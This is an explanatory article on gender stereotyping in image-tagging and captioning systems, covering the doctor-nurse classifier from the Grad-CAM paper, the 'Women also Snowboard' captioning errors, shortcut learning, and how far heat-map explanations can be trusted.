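# Gender stereotyping in image tagging: the doctor-nurse and snowboarder-man errors

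## What are the doctor-nurse and snowboarder-man errors, and how does a machine tag a picture?

Image tagging systems automatically describe pictures in words. A system may attach short labels, called tags, such as "nurse" or "snowboard", or it may write a whole sentence. People use these descriptions to search photo collections, and software for blind and partially sighted people reads them aloud. Gender stereotyping occurs when a description follows a familiar pairing, such as men with snowboards or women with nursing, but the picture shows something else.

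The doctor-nurse and snowboarder-man errors are the standard examples of gender stereotyping in image tagging. In the doctor-nurse error, the system gets a woman's job wrong, labelling a photograph of a female doctor in a white coat "nurse". *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a method for drawing a heat map of the image regions that raised a label's score, reported this error in a system trained by its own researchers. In the snowboarder-man error, the system gets a woman's gender wrong, describing a woman on a snow slope or at an office desk as "a man", though the rest of the description may be correct. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) traced such mistakes to the objects around the person, such as a laptop.

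### Four kinds of tagging system

The simplest design is a classifier. Its builders fix a list of labels before training, and the system can return only those labels. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, reduces the picture to a set of measurements (features) and uses them to compute a score for each label. If exactly one label must apply, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the system returns the most probable label. If several may apply, as with "person", "snowboard" and "tree", each label has its own probability, and the system returns every label above a threshold. The doctor-nurse classifier had two labels. It could not return "surgeon" or "unclear", so it labeled even ambiguous pictures as one of the two occupations.

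A captioning model writes a sentence. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, described an influential version built at Google. One network compresses the whole picture into a single list of numbers, or vector. A second network takes that vector and computes a probability for every word in its dictionary as the first word of the caption. The chosen word goes back in as input, the network computes probabilities for the next word, and so on until it produces a special stop word. For a sentence S made of words S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and an image I, the probability of the whole caption is

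p(S | I) = p(S₁ | I) × p(S₂ | I, S₁) × p(S₃ | I, S₁, S₂) × …

At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial sentences and extends them, because choosing only the best word each time gave worse captions.

Stereotypes can enter this procedure in two ways. The vector covers the entire scene, so snow and a snowboard can raise the probability of "man" just as a beard can. And once "man" or "woman" is in the sentence, it becomes part of the input for every later word, including the words for what the person is doing. Captioning models also tend to mention gender unprompted, because the captions they are trained on do. Burns and colleagues counted more than 200,000 words for people in the training captions of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, and over half of those words were gendered.

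Contrastive models work by comparing pictures with texts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presented the best-known one, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network turns pictures into vectors, another does the same for texts, and training adjusts both so that the vectors for a picture and its own text point in nearly the same direction. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of every false combination of picture and text in the batch.

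To tag a photograph with CLIP, someone writes a list of phrases, such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and the model ranks them by similarity to the picture. The list can include any phrase, but the resulting probabilities compare only the phrases on it, so the choice of phrases affects the result. When Radford and colleagues added the category "child" to a set of labels for faces, the model placed far fewer people under 20 in crime-related or non-human animal categories, even though the model and the pictures were unchanged.

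Most recent systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a system with three parts. A vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors. A "merger" compresses each two-by-two block of these vectors into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the picture and question together and writes its answer word by word, much as a captioning model does. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the preceding Qwen generation, the picture vectors are placed in the language model's input just like word vectors.

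The designs therefore overlap. The vision encoder in that earlier Qwen generation began its training with a CLIP-style objective, so any associations it absorbed from web captions were there before anyone asked it a question. The language model adds associations from text. The wording of the question also affects the answer, because "Describe this picture" lets the model omit both job and gender, while "Is this a doctor or a nurse?" forces a choice between two labels, as the two-label classifier does.

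### Learning from examples

These systems are trained on examples and contain no written definition of a doctor or a woman. Their builders supply pictures, each with the label or caption that counts as correct. The training program computes a number called the loss, which grows with the mismatch between the system's output and the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Because the loss measures only agreement with the examples, it is the same whether the system reaches a correct answer from the stethoscope or from the hairstyle.

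Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule of the second sort a shortcut. It does well on familiar data and fails when conditions change. Their toy example is a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had used location instead of shape. Location fitted every training example as well as shape did. The same thing happens with photographs when a system recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach.

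Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, imagine a collection of 80 pictures in which 30 women are painting and 10 are not, while 10 men are painting and 30 are not. A system that ignored brushes and canvases and tagged every woman "painting" and every man "not painting" would be right 60 times out of 80. So would a system that ignored faces and tagged "woman" wherever it detected painting and "man" elsewhere. The same co-occurrences (how often two things appear together in the examples) can therefore make it useful to guess the activity from the gender and the gender from the activity.

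Real systems usually have better evidence than this and combine several cues, so a shortcut may not decide every picture. It probably matters most when the proper evidence is faint, such as when a doctor has no stethoscope in view or a snowboarder is far from the camera. Heat maps give some indication of which cue most influenced the decision. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) used them to sort explanations for a doctor-nurse classifier, treating a focus on the face or head as a sign of bias and a focus on clothing or the stethoscope as legitimate.

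Ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Developers commonly measure accuracy on a random part of their collection that they have set aside, but those pictures contain the same pairings as the rest, so the shortcut still works. Geirhos and colleagues also doubted that size alone would help, since large collections gathered from the world keep the world's regularities. Newer training methods can also introduce errors through the captions. For Qwen3-VL, an earlier Qwen model rewrote web captions to make them fuller and more fluent, and the new model trained on the rewritten text. If a rewritten caption contained a wrong gender word, training would treat that word as correct.

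### Two routes to a wrong description

Wang and Russakovsky separate the two directions of influence. A gender-to-role error is a wrong role or activity tag caused by the person's apparent gender, such as the doctor-nurse error. A context-to-gender error is a wrong gender word caused by the objects or scene around the person, as with the snowboarder. The table shows the possible results when a system reports both gender and role for a picture of a woman who is a doctor.

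| True answer: woman, doctor | Predicted gender: woman | Predicted gender: man |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted role: doctor** | Correct | "Man, doctor": the pattern of a context-to-gender error |
| **Predicted role: nurse** | "Woman, nurse": the pattern of a gender-to-role error | "Man, nurse": both wrong, and no stereotype predicts it |

Both stereotyped mistakes produce a conventional pair of tags, either man with doctor or woman with nurse. Someone who finds too many of these pairs in a system's output also needs the correct tags to tell whether the system got the gender or the occupation wrong.

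Even then, a single picture in the wrong cell proves little, because any classifier will mistake some doctors for nurses. The evidence lies in a comparison: female doctors become "nurse" more often than male doctors do, or the tag changes between two parallel images, which show the same scene and differ only in the person's apparent gender. The second test is the stricter one. Men and women in ordinary photographs also differ in clothing, pose and setting, and any of these might account for a gap in error rates. Wang and Russakovsky themselves caution that the arrows in their notation mark a direction and make no claim about causes. (Their formulas come later, with the question of why a model can exceed the skew in its data.)

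Keeping the two routes apart matters in practice because a remedy for one may not fix the other. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a developer who replaces "man" and "woman" with "person" in every caption removes context-to-gender errors. The system can still assign roles by gender, since the hair and faces remain in the picture. The doctor-nurse classifier did so even though neither of its two labels was a gender word.

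Correcting the gender word in a caption can make the rest of the caption less accurate. Wang and Russakovsky examined captions from a model that Burns and colleagues had designed to base its gender words on the person. For one photograph, an older system had described a man selling bananas at a market. The newer model correctly wrote "woman", but described her in a red dress, holding an umbrella. They give this as one of several captions in which a better gender word came with a new, stereotyped mistake about the rest of the scene. They found the effect only for certain objects, so a trade-off shouldn't be expected every time, but it is worth measuring both how the scene affects the gender word and how the gender word affects the description of the scene.

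### What "gender" means in these studies

Researchers comparing how female and male doctors fare record perceived gender, because a photograph cannot establish a person's actual gender. In *VisoGender* (2023), a test collection of people at work, an outside annotator judges whether a person presents as masculine or feminine from the face, clothing, hair and similar signals. The label may differ from the person's own identity. Other studies take gender from existing captions. Burns and colleagues labelled a COCO picture "woman" if at least one of its captions used that word and none used "man", and the reverse for "man". They discarded pictures whose captions used both.

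Such labels reflect the caption writers' assumptions. Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators specify gender even when nothing visible confirms it, and may write "man" for a snowboarder whose gender is hidden. A model that also writes "man" will be scored as correct. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) acknowledges that the people in the pictures have no say, and proposes that they should be able to supply and update the information themselves.

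Nearly all of this work also uses two gender categories. Os Keyes reviewed 58 papers on facial recognition and found a binary model of gender in more than 90% of them, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases and repeatedly found the labels "male" and "female", rarely with an explanation of how annotators had chosen between them. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) still used binary labels to test six vision-language models, but noted that these do not capture the full range of identities.

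Adding a third label is not a simple fix. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) uses "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine" and deliberately omits "non-binary", because nobody can tell a person's gender identity from an image. As a result, the error counts leave out non-binary people, since neither label would be right for them. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) shows some of what such counts miss. It tested commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs of people who had stated their own gender. The face-analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could return a non-binary gender.

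Neither Burns and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues count a neutral word such as "person" as an error, so a model that never mentions gender would score perfectly. Xiang and colleagues therefore also report how often each model names a gender, and a low error rate means little without that figure.

Perceived gender is arguably the right thing to measure for the gender-to-role error, because a tagging system works only from appearance. If people who look like women to annotators are tagged "nurse" more often than equally qualified people who look like men, the finding holds whatever their identities. Perceived gender is a weaker measure for the context-to-gender error, because a gender word is counted as wrong when it disagrees with an annotator's judgment. If annotators took a transgender man for a woman and a model called him "a man", the study would count the correct word as a mistake.

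## Why did an image classifier take female doctors for nurses?

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues built the doctor-nurse classifier as a small demonstration in *Grad-CAM* that their heat maps could expose a fault in a training set. They started from VGG-16, a standard network that could already sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on the much smaller task of telling doctors from nurses.

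The pictures were the top 250 results for each job from a popular image search engine. The network did well on search results held out from training. On a separate test set it scored only 82%, and its mistakes included tagging several female doctors "nurse" and male nurses "doctor". A later version of *Grad-CAM* adds that this test set had a balanced mix of men and women in both jobs.

Heat maps suggested that the network made the error because it relied on the face and hairstyle. This was consistent with the search results used for training, in which men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per job the same, and retrained the network. Its error rate on the balanced test fell from 18% to 10%.

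### What gender was worth to the network

To illustrate how useful gender was, suppose a rule, which was not part of the experiment, tags every man "doctor" and every woman "nurse". Given 100 doctors and 100 nurses with the search engine's gender proportions, it tags 78 doctors and 93 nurses correctly, or 85.5% overall. On a gender-balanced set, it is right 50% of the time for each job.

The real network scored 82% on balanced pictures, so it cannot have relied on gender alone for every picture. It must have used clothing or other evidence most of the time. A network would get the same score if it relied on gender alone for one test picture in five and matched the retrained network's 90% on the rest (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%).

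A more realistic learner combines gender with clothing. Suppose that white coats are three times as common on doctors as on nurses, and that within each job men and women wear them equally often. For a person in a white coat, the odds are then

odds of doctor to nurse = (share of doctors of that gender ÷ share of nurses of that gender) × 3

For a woman, this gives odds of (22 ÷ 93) × 3 ≈ 0.71, or about a 42% chance of being a doctor. For a man, it gives odds of (78 ÷ 7) × 3 ≈ 33, or about a 97% chance. If the data are balanced, the fraction in brackets equals one, so the odds are 3 to 1 and both have a 75% chance.

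Trained on the skewed data, this learner therefore tags a woman "nurse" and a man "doctor" when both wear the same coat. It would tag a woman "doctor" only if her clothing were more than 4.2 times as common on doctors as on nurses, and a man "nurse" only if his were about 11 times as common on nurses as on doctors.

The 42% is correct for the search results, where, under these assumptions, fewer than half of the women in white coats would be doctors. It is wrong for groups with other proportions, such as the balanced test set. A neural network does not do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes its probabilities towards the same values because they give the lowest loss on the skewed pictures.

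### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, meaning it slides small pattern detectors across the picture. In its last convolutional layer, each detector produces a feature map, a 14-by-14 grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears. Late layers like this one respond to fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserve information about their location.

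Grad-CAM starts from one label, say "nurse", and takes the network's raw score for it, before softmax. It then computes a gradient for every cell of every feature map: the rate at which the "nurse" score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all the cells of a map gives that map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for "nurse", Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

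L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top as colour.

In a made-up example, a network has only two feature maps, one for long hair and one for stethoscopes, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 for "nurse". In a cell over the head, the hair map has a value of 3 and the stethoscope map 0, so the total is 2.4 and the cell is highlighted. In a cell over the chest, the hair map has a value of 0 and the stethoscope map 4, so the total is −2, which is set to zero. The "nurse" map therefore shows only the hair. The stethoscope might show up on the "doctor" map, which has its own gradients and weights.

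Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from the maps because cells with negative values probably belong to some other label. When they skipped this step, the error rate in a test of how well the maps located objects rose from about 60% to 75%.

The published maps for the doctor-nurse task compare the original network with the retrained one on three photographs. Both networks correctly tagged the person in one photograph "nurse", but the original network's map centred on the face and the retrained network's on the short sleeves. The other two photographs showed doctors, whom the original network tagged "nurse", with the heat on the face and hairstyle. The retrained network tagged them "doctor", with the heat on the white coat and stethoscope. The nurse photograph is perhaps the most useful, since both networks tagged it correctly and accuracy figures would not have shown the difference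 between them.

### How far to trust the maps

The retraining is better evidence than the maps that gender caused some of the errors, because changing the gender mix reduced them. But the classes stayed the same size, so new pictures must have replaced old ones, and the new ones may also have differed in clothing, setting or quality. The researchers reported "several" stereotyped errors but gave no count by gender, so readers cannot check whether the eight-point gain came from fewer errors on female doctors and male nurses. The experiment was also very small, with 250 pictures per job, and the later version of *Grad-CAM* calls it a "proof-of-concept", which seems accurate.

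The maps are coarse. Heat over someone's head could reflect hair length, age, skin colour or a cap, and a person has to decide which. The researchers drew the boxes marking correct and incorrect focus by hand.

The researchers checked Grad-CAM against a more direct method, which covers patches of a picture and records how much the score changes. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was weak, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 scored by three rival methods.

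Later work found a more basic problem with Grad-CAM, which can highlight parts of a picture that the network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network closely modelled on VGG-16 with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect its answer. Grad-CAM still put about 22% of its map's strength in that strip. The researchers trace the fault to the averaging step, which gives each feature map one weight for the whole picture, even if the network uses that feature only in some places. A variant called HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for every cell, highlighted nothing in the strip, but it also blanked out a large area that the network could use.

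Grad-CAM does better when researchers plant an obvious shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained to depend on an artificial marker. The network scored 98% on pictures with the marker and 63% on pictures without it. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the marker in every marked picture and on the same spot in 92% of unmarked ones. The textbook counts this as a success because the network's inner workings still depended on that spot. But anyone looking at a single map from an unmarked picture would see heat over an ordinary patch.

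A shortcut is also easier to find if someone already suspects it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested several other explanation methods, though not Grad-CAM. Methods that highlight parts of a picture could confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspected, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They were much less useful for unsuspected or hard-to-see shortcuts, such as a blurred background, and sometimes indicated a shortcut that the network did not use. In a study with 200 people, none of the methods helped participants who had not heard about the possible shortcuts beforehand. Gender is a relatively easy shortcut to check for, because faces and hair are visible and the stereotype about nurses is familiar.

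A heat map of a test photograph also doesn't show which training pictures the network learned the cue from. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) try to show this by highlighting the regions of particular training pictures that most influenced a given answer. In the doctor-nurse experiment, the evidence linking the cue to the training data was the gender shares in the search results.

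### Turning heat maps into a bias score

If heat maps show when a network relies on faces, counting how often they do so might measure its bias without anyone labelling the people by gender. Schrasing Tong and Lalana Kagal tested this idea in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. They collected new pictures of doctors and nurses from Google, in eight groups of 200 balanced by gender and skin colour. They then fine-tuned five copies of AlexNet, an older image network, each on a different ratio of men to women among the doctors and the reverse ratio among the nurses.

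The resulting accuracies supply the breakdown by gender that the original experiment lacked:

| Men : women among training doctors (reversed for nurses) | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 81.0% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 77.5% |
| 3 : 1 | 77.8% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| 1 : 1 | 79.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 72.1% |
| 1 : 3 | 71.4% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 72.1% |
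| 0 : 1 | 66.7% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 53.5% |

When all the training doctors were men and all the nurses women, the network recognised 81.0% of male doctors but only 62.8% of female ones. When all the training doctors were women, it recognised male doctors less often than female ones. The direction of the error followed the gender mix in the training pictures, which is stronger evidence than the original experiment gave that the mix causes the error.

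Milder skew mattered much less. The 3:1 network averaged 76.6% across the four groups, close to the balanced network's 77.8%, while the 1:0 network averaged 69.6%. The search results in the original experiment fell between the 3:1 and 1:0 mixes. Only one network was trained on each mix, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

To score the maps, Tong and Kagal examined 50 from each of the four groups for every network. They counted a map as a sign of bias if the heat significantly overlapped the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear. A hijab counted, for example, but a surgical cap did not, since men and women both wear them. They then calculated three scores:

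- the percentage of maps that both focused on such features and came with a wrong tag;
- the percentage of maps that focused on such features, whether the tag was right or wrong;
- the difference between men's and women's error rates among the pictures with such maps, averaged over the two jobs.

A fourth score used TCAV, which tests whether a concept defined by the user's example pictures raises the classifier's output for a label. This score compared the effects of the concepts "men" and "women". The table compares all four scores with the actual gap in accuracy between men and women in the same job.

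| Men : women among training doctors | Actual gap (points) | Wrong tag with face or hair focus | All maps with face or hair focus | Difference in error rates | TCAV difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 19.4 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 59.6 | 44.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| 0 : 1 | 25.9 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

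(The 2.0 for the balanced network looks like a slip, since the accuracies in the same paper give a gap of 4.0.)

None of the scores measures the gap well. The share of maps with a face or hair focus barely changed, from 16% for the balanced network to 20% for the 3:1 network, whose actual gap was small. The difference in error rates followed the gap more closely, but greatly overstated it and ranked the 1:0 network as more biased than the 0:1 network, when the reverse was true. It also relied on very few pictures: for the 1:0 network, 7 errors among 8 female doctors and 3 among 10 male doctors. TCAV clearly distinguished the balanced network from the others, but gave the 3:1 network a higher score than the 0:1 network, whose actual gap was seven times as large.

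One reason for the poor fit is that a map can highlight a face even when a different face would not have changed the answer. One of the networks that Tong and Kagal trained to tell basketball players from volleyball players strongly associated women with volleyball, yet it correctly tagged a woman as a basketball player while the map focused on her face. Another reason is that even the balanced doctor-nurse network produced 32 maps out of 200 that focused on the face, and a developer without a balanced network for comparison could not know how many to subtract. The set-up may also have contributed, since Tong and Kagal retrained only the layers above the feature maps, so the features were the same in all five networks.

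Researchers still use these maps as evidence of what a network relies on. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) used Grad-CAM and a related method to assess whether corrective training had made gender classifiers rely less on irrelevant cues. Tong and Kagal suggest that the maps may have an advantage because one map can reveal several kinds of bias at once, though in their tests most maps showed only the most prominent one. For gender alone, they found that inspecting the maps took about as much work as labelling the pictures by hand, and the labels gave the accuracy gap directly.

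## Why did captioning systems call women men?

A doctor-nurse classifier can only get a person's job wrong, but a captioning model can also get their gender wrong because it usually mentions it. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns and colleagues measured how often one captioning model chose the wrong gender word and which parts of the picture influenced the choice.

"Women Also Snowboard" compares a repaired model called Equalizer with a baseline built on Show and Tell, a Google design that writes captions word by word. The baseline was first trained on all of COCO, then trained further on COCO pictures whose human captions mentioned a man or a woman but not both.

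The pictures showed roughly three men for every woman, and COCO as a whole has a similar skew. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) sorted the 118,287 training pictures of the 2017 edition by the gendered words in their captions, and found 30,541 with only male words and 11,781 with only female ones. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had annotators look at 28,315 people in COCO pictures. The annotators judged 47.4% to be male and 23.7% female, and were unsure about most of the rest.

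### How often the baseline was wrong

| Person in the picture | Correct gender word | Wrong gender word | No gender word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 46.28% | 34.11% | 19.61% |
| Man | 75.05% | 4.23% | 20.72% |

When the baseline named a gender in its captions, it got the gender wrong for 42% of women and 5% of men.

Burns and colleagues did not count "person" or "player" as an error, because they wanted a model to use a neutral word when someone's gender was not obvious. This rule does not explain the gap between men and women, since the baseline used neutral words about equally often for both.

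The overall error rate was only 12.83%, because most of the test pictures showed men:

overall error = (share of women × error for women) + (share of men × error for men)

If women make up 29% of the pictures, the overall error rate is 0.29 × 34.11% + 0.71 × 4.23% ≈ 12.9%, close to the reported figure. Burns and colleagues also tested the same model on 500 pictures of women and 500 of men. The overall error rose to 19.30% because pictures of women, on which the model erred far more often, now made up half of the test. A model that wrote "man" for everybody would get every woman wrong, but its error rate would be only 25% on a test set with three men to each woman.

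Standard caption-quality scores are no better at exposing the problem, because they compare the whole sentence with human captions, and usually only one word in about nine indicates gender. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) found a model that called 26.8% of women men and still scored competitively.

Tang and colleagues tested eleven captioning models, some of which were the same design trained in two ways. Their test set had 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, chosen so that most objects appeared about equally often with each. On average, the models used the wrong gender word for 16.7% of women and 7.7% of men, and ten of the eleven did worse on women. The problem was therefore not specific to Show and Tell, though the gap was smaller than in the 2018 study.

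The gender labels in these tests come from captions, so some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Zhao and colleagues checked 5,413 pictures labelled by essentially the same rule as in the 2018 study. Their annotators agreed with 66.3% of the labels and contradicted 1.4%. They could not reliably assign a single gender to the remaining 32.3%, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. Labels that gave the wrong gender are far too rare to explain an error rate of 34%, but the unclear pictures could have affected it.

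In a workshop version of the 2018 study, Burns and colleagues reported results for pictures in which at least four of the five captions mentioned gender. The baseline used the right gender word for 86.2% of men and 62.8% of women in these pictures. The gap remained large even when most annotators had thought the gender clear enough to mention.

### Evidence from outside the person

Show and Tell receives the picture once, before it writes the first word, as a single list of numbers for the whole scene. Vinyals and colleagues tried supplying the picture again at every step and got worse results. Nothing in ordinary training requires the gender word to depend on the person rather than the rest of the scene.

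Burns and colleagues tested the models on pictures in which they had hidden each person by filling in the outline with the picture's average colour. Ideally, a model would then write male and female words equally often. Even Equalizer, which they had trained on such pictures, wrote male words about twice as often as female ones. The baseline's ratio was above 3.45 to 1, though they give no exact figure. The outline was still visible, so posture and size may have influenced the choice of words, but faces, hair and clothing could not have.

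They also made heat maps for the words "man" and "woman". They gave the model a human-written caption and used Grad-CAM to find the parts of the picture that raised the probability of the caption's gender word. As a more direct check, they divided the picture into a ten-by-ten grid, blanked out one cell at a time and recorded how much the probability fell.

To score the maps, they used a test called the pointing game. It takes the hottest point on each map and counts a hit if the point falls inside the person's outline, which COCO supplies. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of pictures. Burns and colleagues ran it on the balanced test set, with these results for the baseline:

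| Method | Hits for women | Hits for men | All | All, with a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 39.8% | 34.3% | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Blanking out cells | 45.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% | 21.3% |

The baseline did better than chance, but in more than half of the pictures the most influential point was not on the person. Grad-CAM can highlight regions that a network is unable to use, but the blanking test gave a similar result. When the most influential point missed the person, it fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases in pictures of women, and on trucks, couches and pizza in pictures of men.

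The maps explain individual mistakes poorly. The model was given a human caption, so the map for a woman shows what supported the word "woman", even if the model would have written "man" by itself. Burns and colleagues say that the model's own captions gave the same trends. More hits also did not mean fewer errors, since the baseline scored more hits for women but made most of its errors on them. One possible reason is that "man" was the default and needed little support from the person, while "woman" needed more.

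A highlighted region inside the person's outline is also a fairly weak sign that the model used good evidence, because the outline includes clothing as well as the face. Tang and colleagues tested a model with an attention mechanism, which weights different regions of the picture for each word the model writes. For the gender word, the region with the most weight fell on the person in 61% of pictures, but the model still called 25.1% of women men. Only about 23% of the total weight was on the person.

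Relying on the surroundings would be expected to make captions more stereotyped than the pictures, and Burns and colleagues found this for several objects. Among captions that mentioned a person in pictures with motorcycles, the share with male words was 0.40 for the human captions and 0.81 for the baseline's. For pictures with umbrellas, the share with female words was 0.40 for the human captions and 0.64 for the baseline's. This exaggeration is called bias amplification.

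The total in the motorcycle figures includes neutral words such as "person", so a share of 0.40 does not mean that most of the motorcyclists were women. The baseline may have reached 0.81 partly by calling women men and partly by writing "man" where people had written "person" or "rider".

### The sentence model's word habits

A captioning model also learns which words tend to go together, whatever the picture shows. Tang and colleagues doubt that this has much effect on the choice of gender word, because that word is on average the second in the caption and usually follows "a" or "the", which fit either gender. They conclude that the errors come mainly from how the models use the picture.

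Their argument covers only the words that come before the gender word. Show and Tell compares whole sentences by multiplying the probabilities of their words, so later words can also affect whether it chooses "man" or "woman". Suppose that for some picture, "woman" has a probability of 0.50 and "man" 0.45, and that "riding a snowboard" has a probability of 0.15 after "woman" and 0.20 after "man" because the training captions more often pair it with men. The sentence about a woman then scores 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 and the one about a man 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.090, so the program outputs "man" even though "woman" was the more likely word at that point. Neither study measured how often this happens.

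When Burns and colleagues retrained the baseline on equal numbers of men and women, its error rate for women barely changed. This suggests that the errors came less from the general excess of men in the captions than from the pairing of each gender with particular objects and scenes.

Common phrases in the training captions have a clearer effect on the rest of the sentence. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, counted 2,658 uses of "a man in a" in the COCO training captions, 433 of them followed by "suit". The captioning model Bhargava examined wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for people wearing neither, and left out the suit for women who were wearing one. So once a model has written "man" for a woman, it may also describe clothes she isn't wearing.

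### Annotators who guessed

Some of the errors began with the people who wrote the training captions, who often supplied a person's gender when the picture did not show it. COCO has five independently written captions for each training picture (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015, *Microsoft COCO Captions*). Vinyals and colleagues called captions of this sort "relatively visual and unbiased" compared with those that photo owners write for their own uploads.

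Tang and colleagues give the example of a picture showing a figure on a snow-covered slope. Two annotators wrote "man", while the others wrote "snowboarder", "person" and "explorer or adventurer". Under the usual rule, the picture is labelled "man" because two annotators mentioned a man and none mentioned a woman. Three people who later checked the label decided that the figure's gender was not visible. In a sample of 400 pictures, such checks confirmed 95% of the "man" labels and 92% of the "woman" labels, and most of the labels that failed were for pictures like this one.

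Bhargava found that annotators guessed both "man" and "woman" when a picture hid the person's gender. Three of five annotators wrote "man" for a blurred motorcyclist doing a wheelie, and three wrote "woman" for someone sitting by the sea under a red umbrella. Guesses of "man" seemed much more common, but Bhargava could not count them without a list of all such pictures.

Annotators also made mistakes when the gender was visible. Bhargava shows two women carrying surfing equipment, and two annotators described each of them as a man. In 77 training pictures, four captions used a female word and one used a male word, while the reverse happened in 47. COCO has fewer pictures of women, so the difference in rates is larger than these counts suggest. For every 1,000 pictures that all five annotators described as female, there were about 26 that four described as female and one as male. For every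 1,000 that all five described as male, there were about 9 that four described as male and one as female.

The 2018 study discarded pictures with both "man" and "woman" in their captions, which removed many of these disagreements but left in guesses that nobody contradicted, such as the ones about the motorcyclist. A model trained on the remaining pictures can learn to associate both motorcycles and unclear figures with the word "man".

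Bhargava's test of a captioning model fits this explanation. In 134 test pictures, at least four of the five annotators had used a neutral word for the person. The model used a male word for 55 of these pictures and a female word for 11. It also leaned toward male words when the person's gender was clearer, calling 74 of 312 women male and 26 of 600 men female.

People also use sport-related names such as "surfer" less often for women and girls than for men and boys. *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) examined the names that people gave to figures in 1,776 sports pictures from a collection that overlaps with COCO. On average, 46% of the names for men and boys referred to the sport, compared with 35% for women and girls. The other names were "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". Only 30.2% of the pictures showed women or girls.

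This habit works against the default to "man", because it gives sportswomen a gender word more often than it does sportsmen. It also tends to leave out the women's sport. Harrison and colleagues found that a model had learned the same pattern, though they tested it on only 89 pictures. A gender-error rate does not detect this pattern, because it counts "surfer" as neutral for everyone.

### Snowboards and umbrellas

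In a supplement, Burns and colleagues give the baseline model's error rates for five objects that appeared unusually often with women and five that appeared unusually often with men. These rates look quite different from the pattern suggested by the 2018 study's title and best-known example, in which captioning models did worst with women in sport.

| Linked with women | Error | Linked with men | Error |
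|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 30.3% | Motorcycle | 8.3% |
| Kitchen | 27.7% | Snowboard | 7.3% |
| Table | 20.0% | Baseball | 7.2% |
| Mobile phone | 17.2% | Skateboard | 2.8% |
| Food | 15.4% | Tie | 1.7% |

These rates combine men and women, so they depend heavily on the gender mix of the people who appear with each object. If 90% of the people on snowboards are men, a model that always writes "man" for a snowboard is wrong only 10% of the time. In kitchens, the human captions mentioned 0.946 women for every man, so a model that always chose the same gender would be wrong about half the time.

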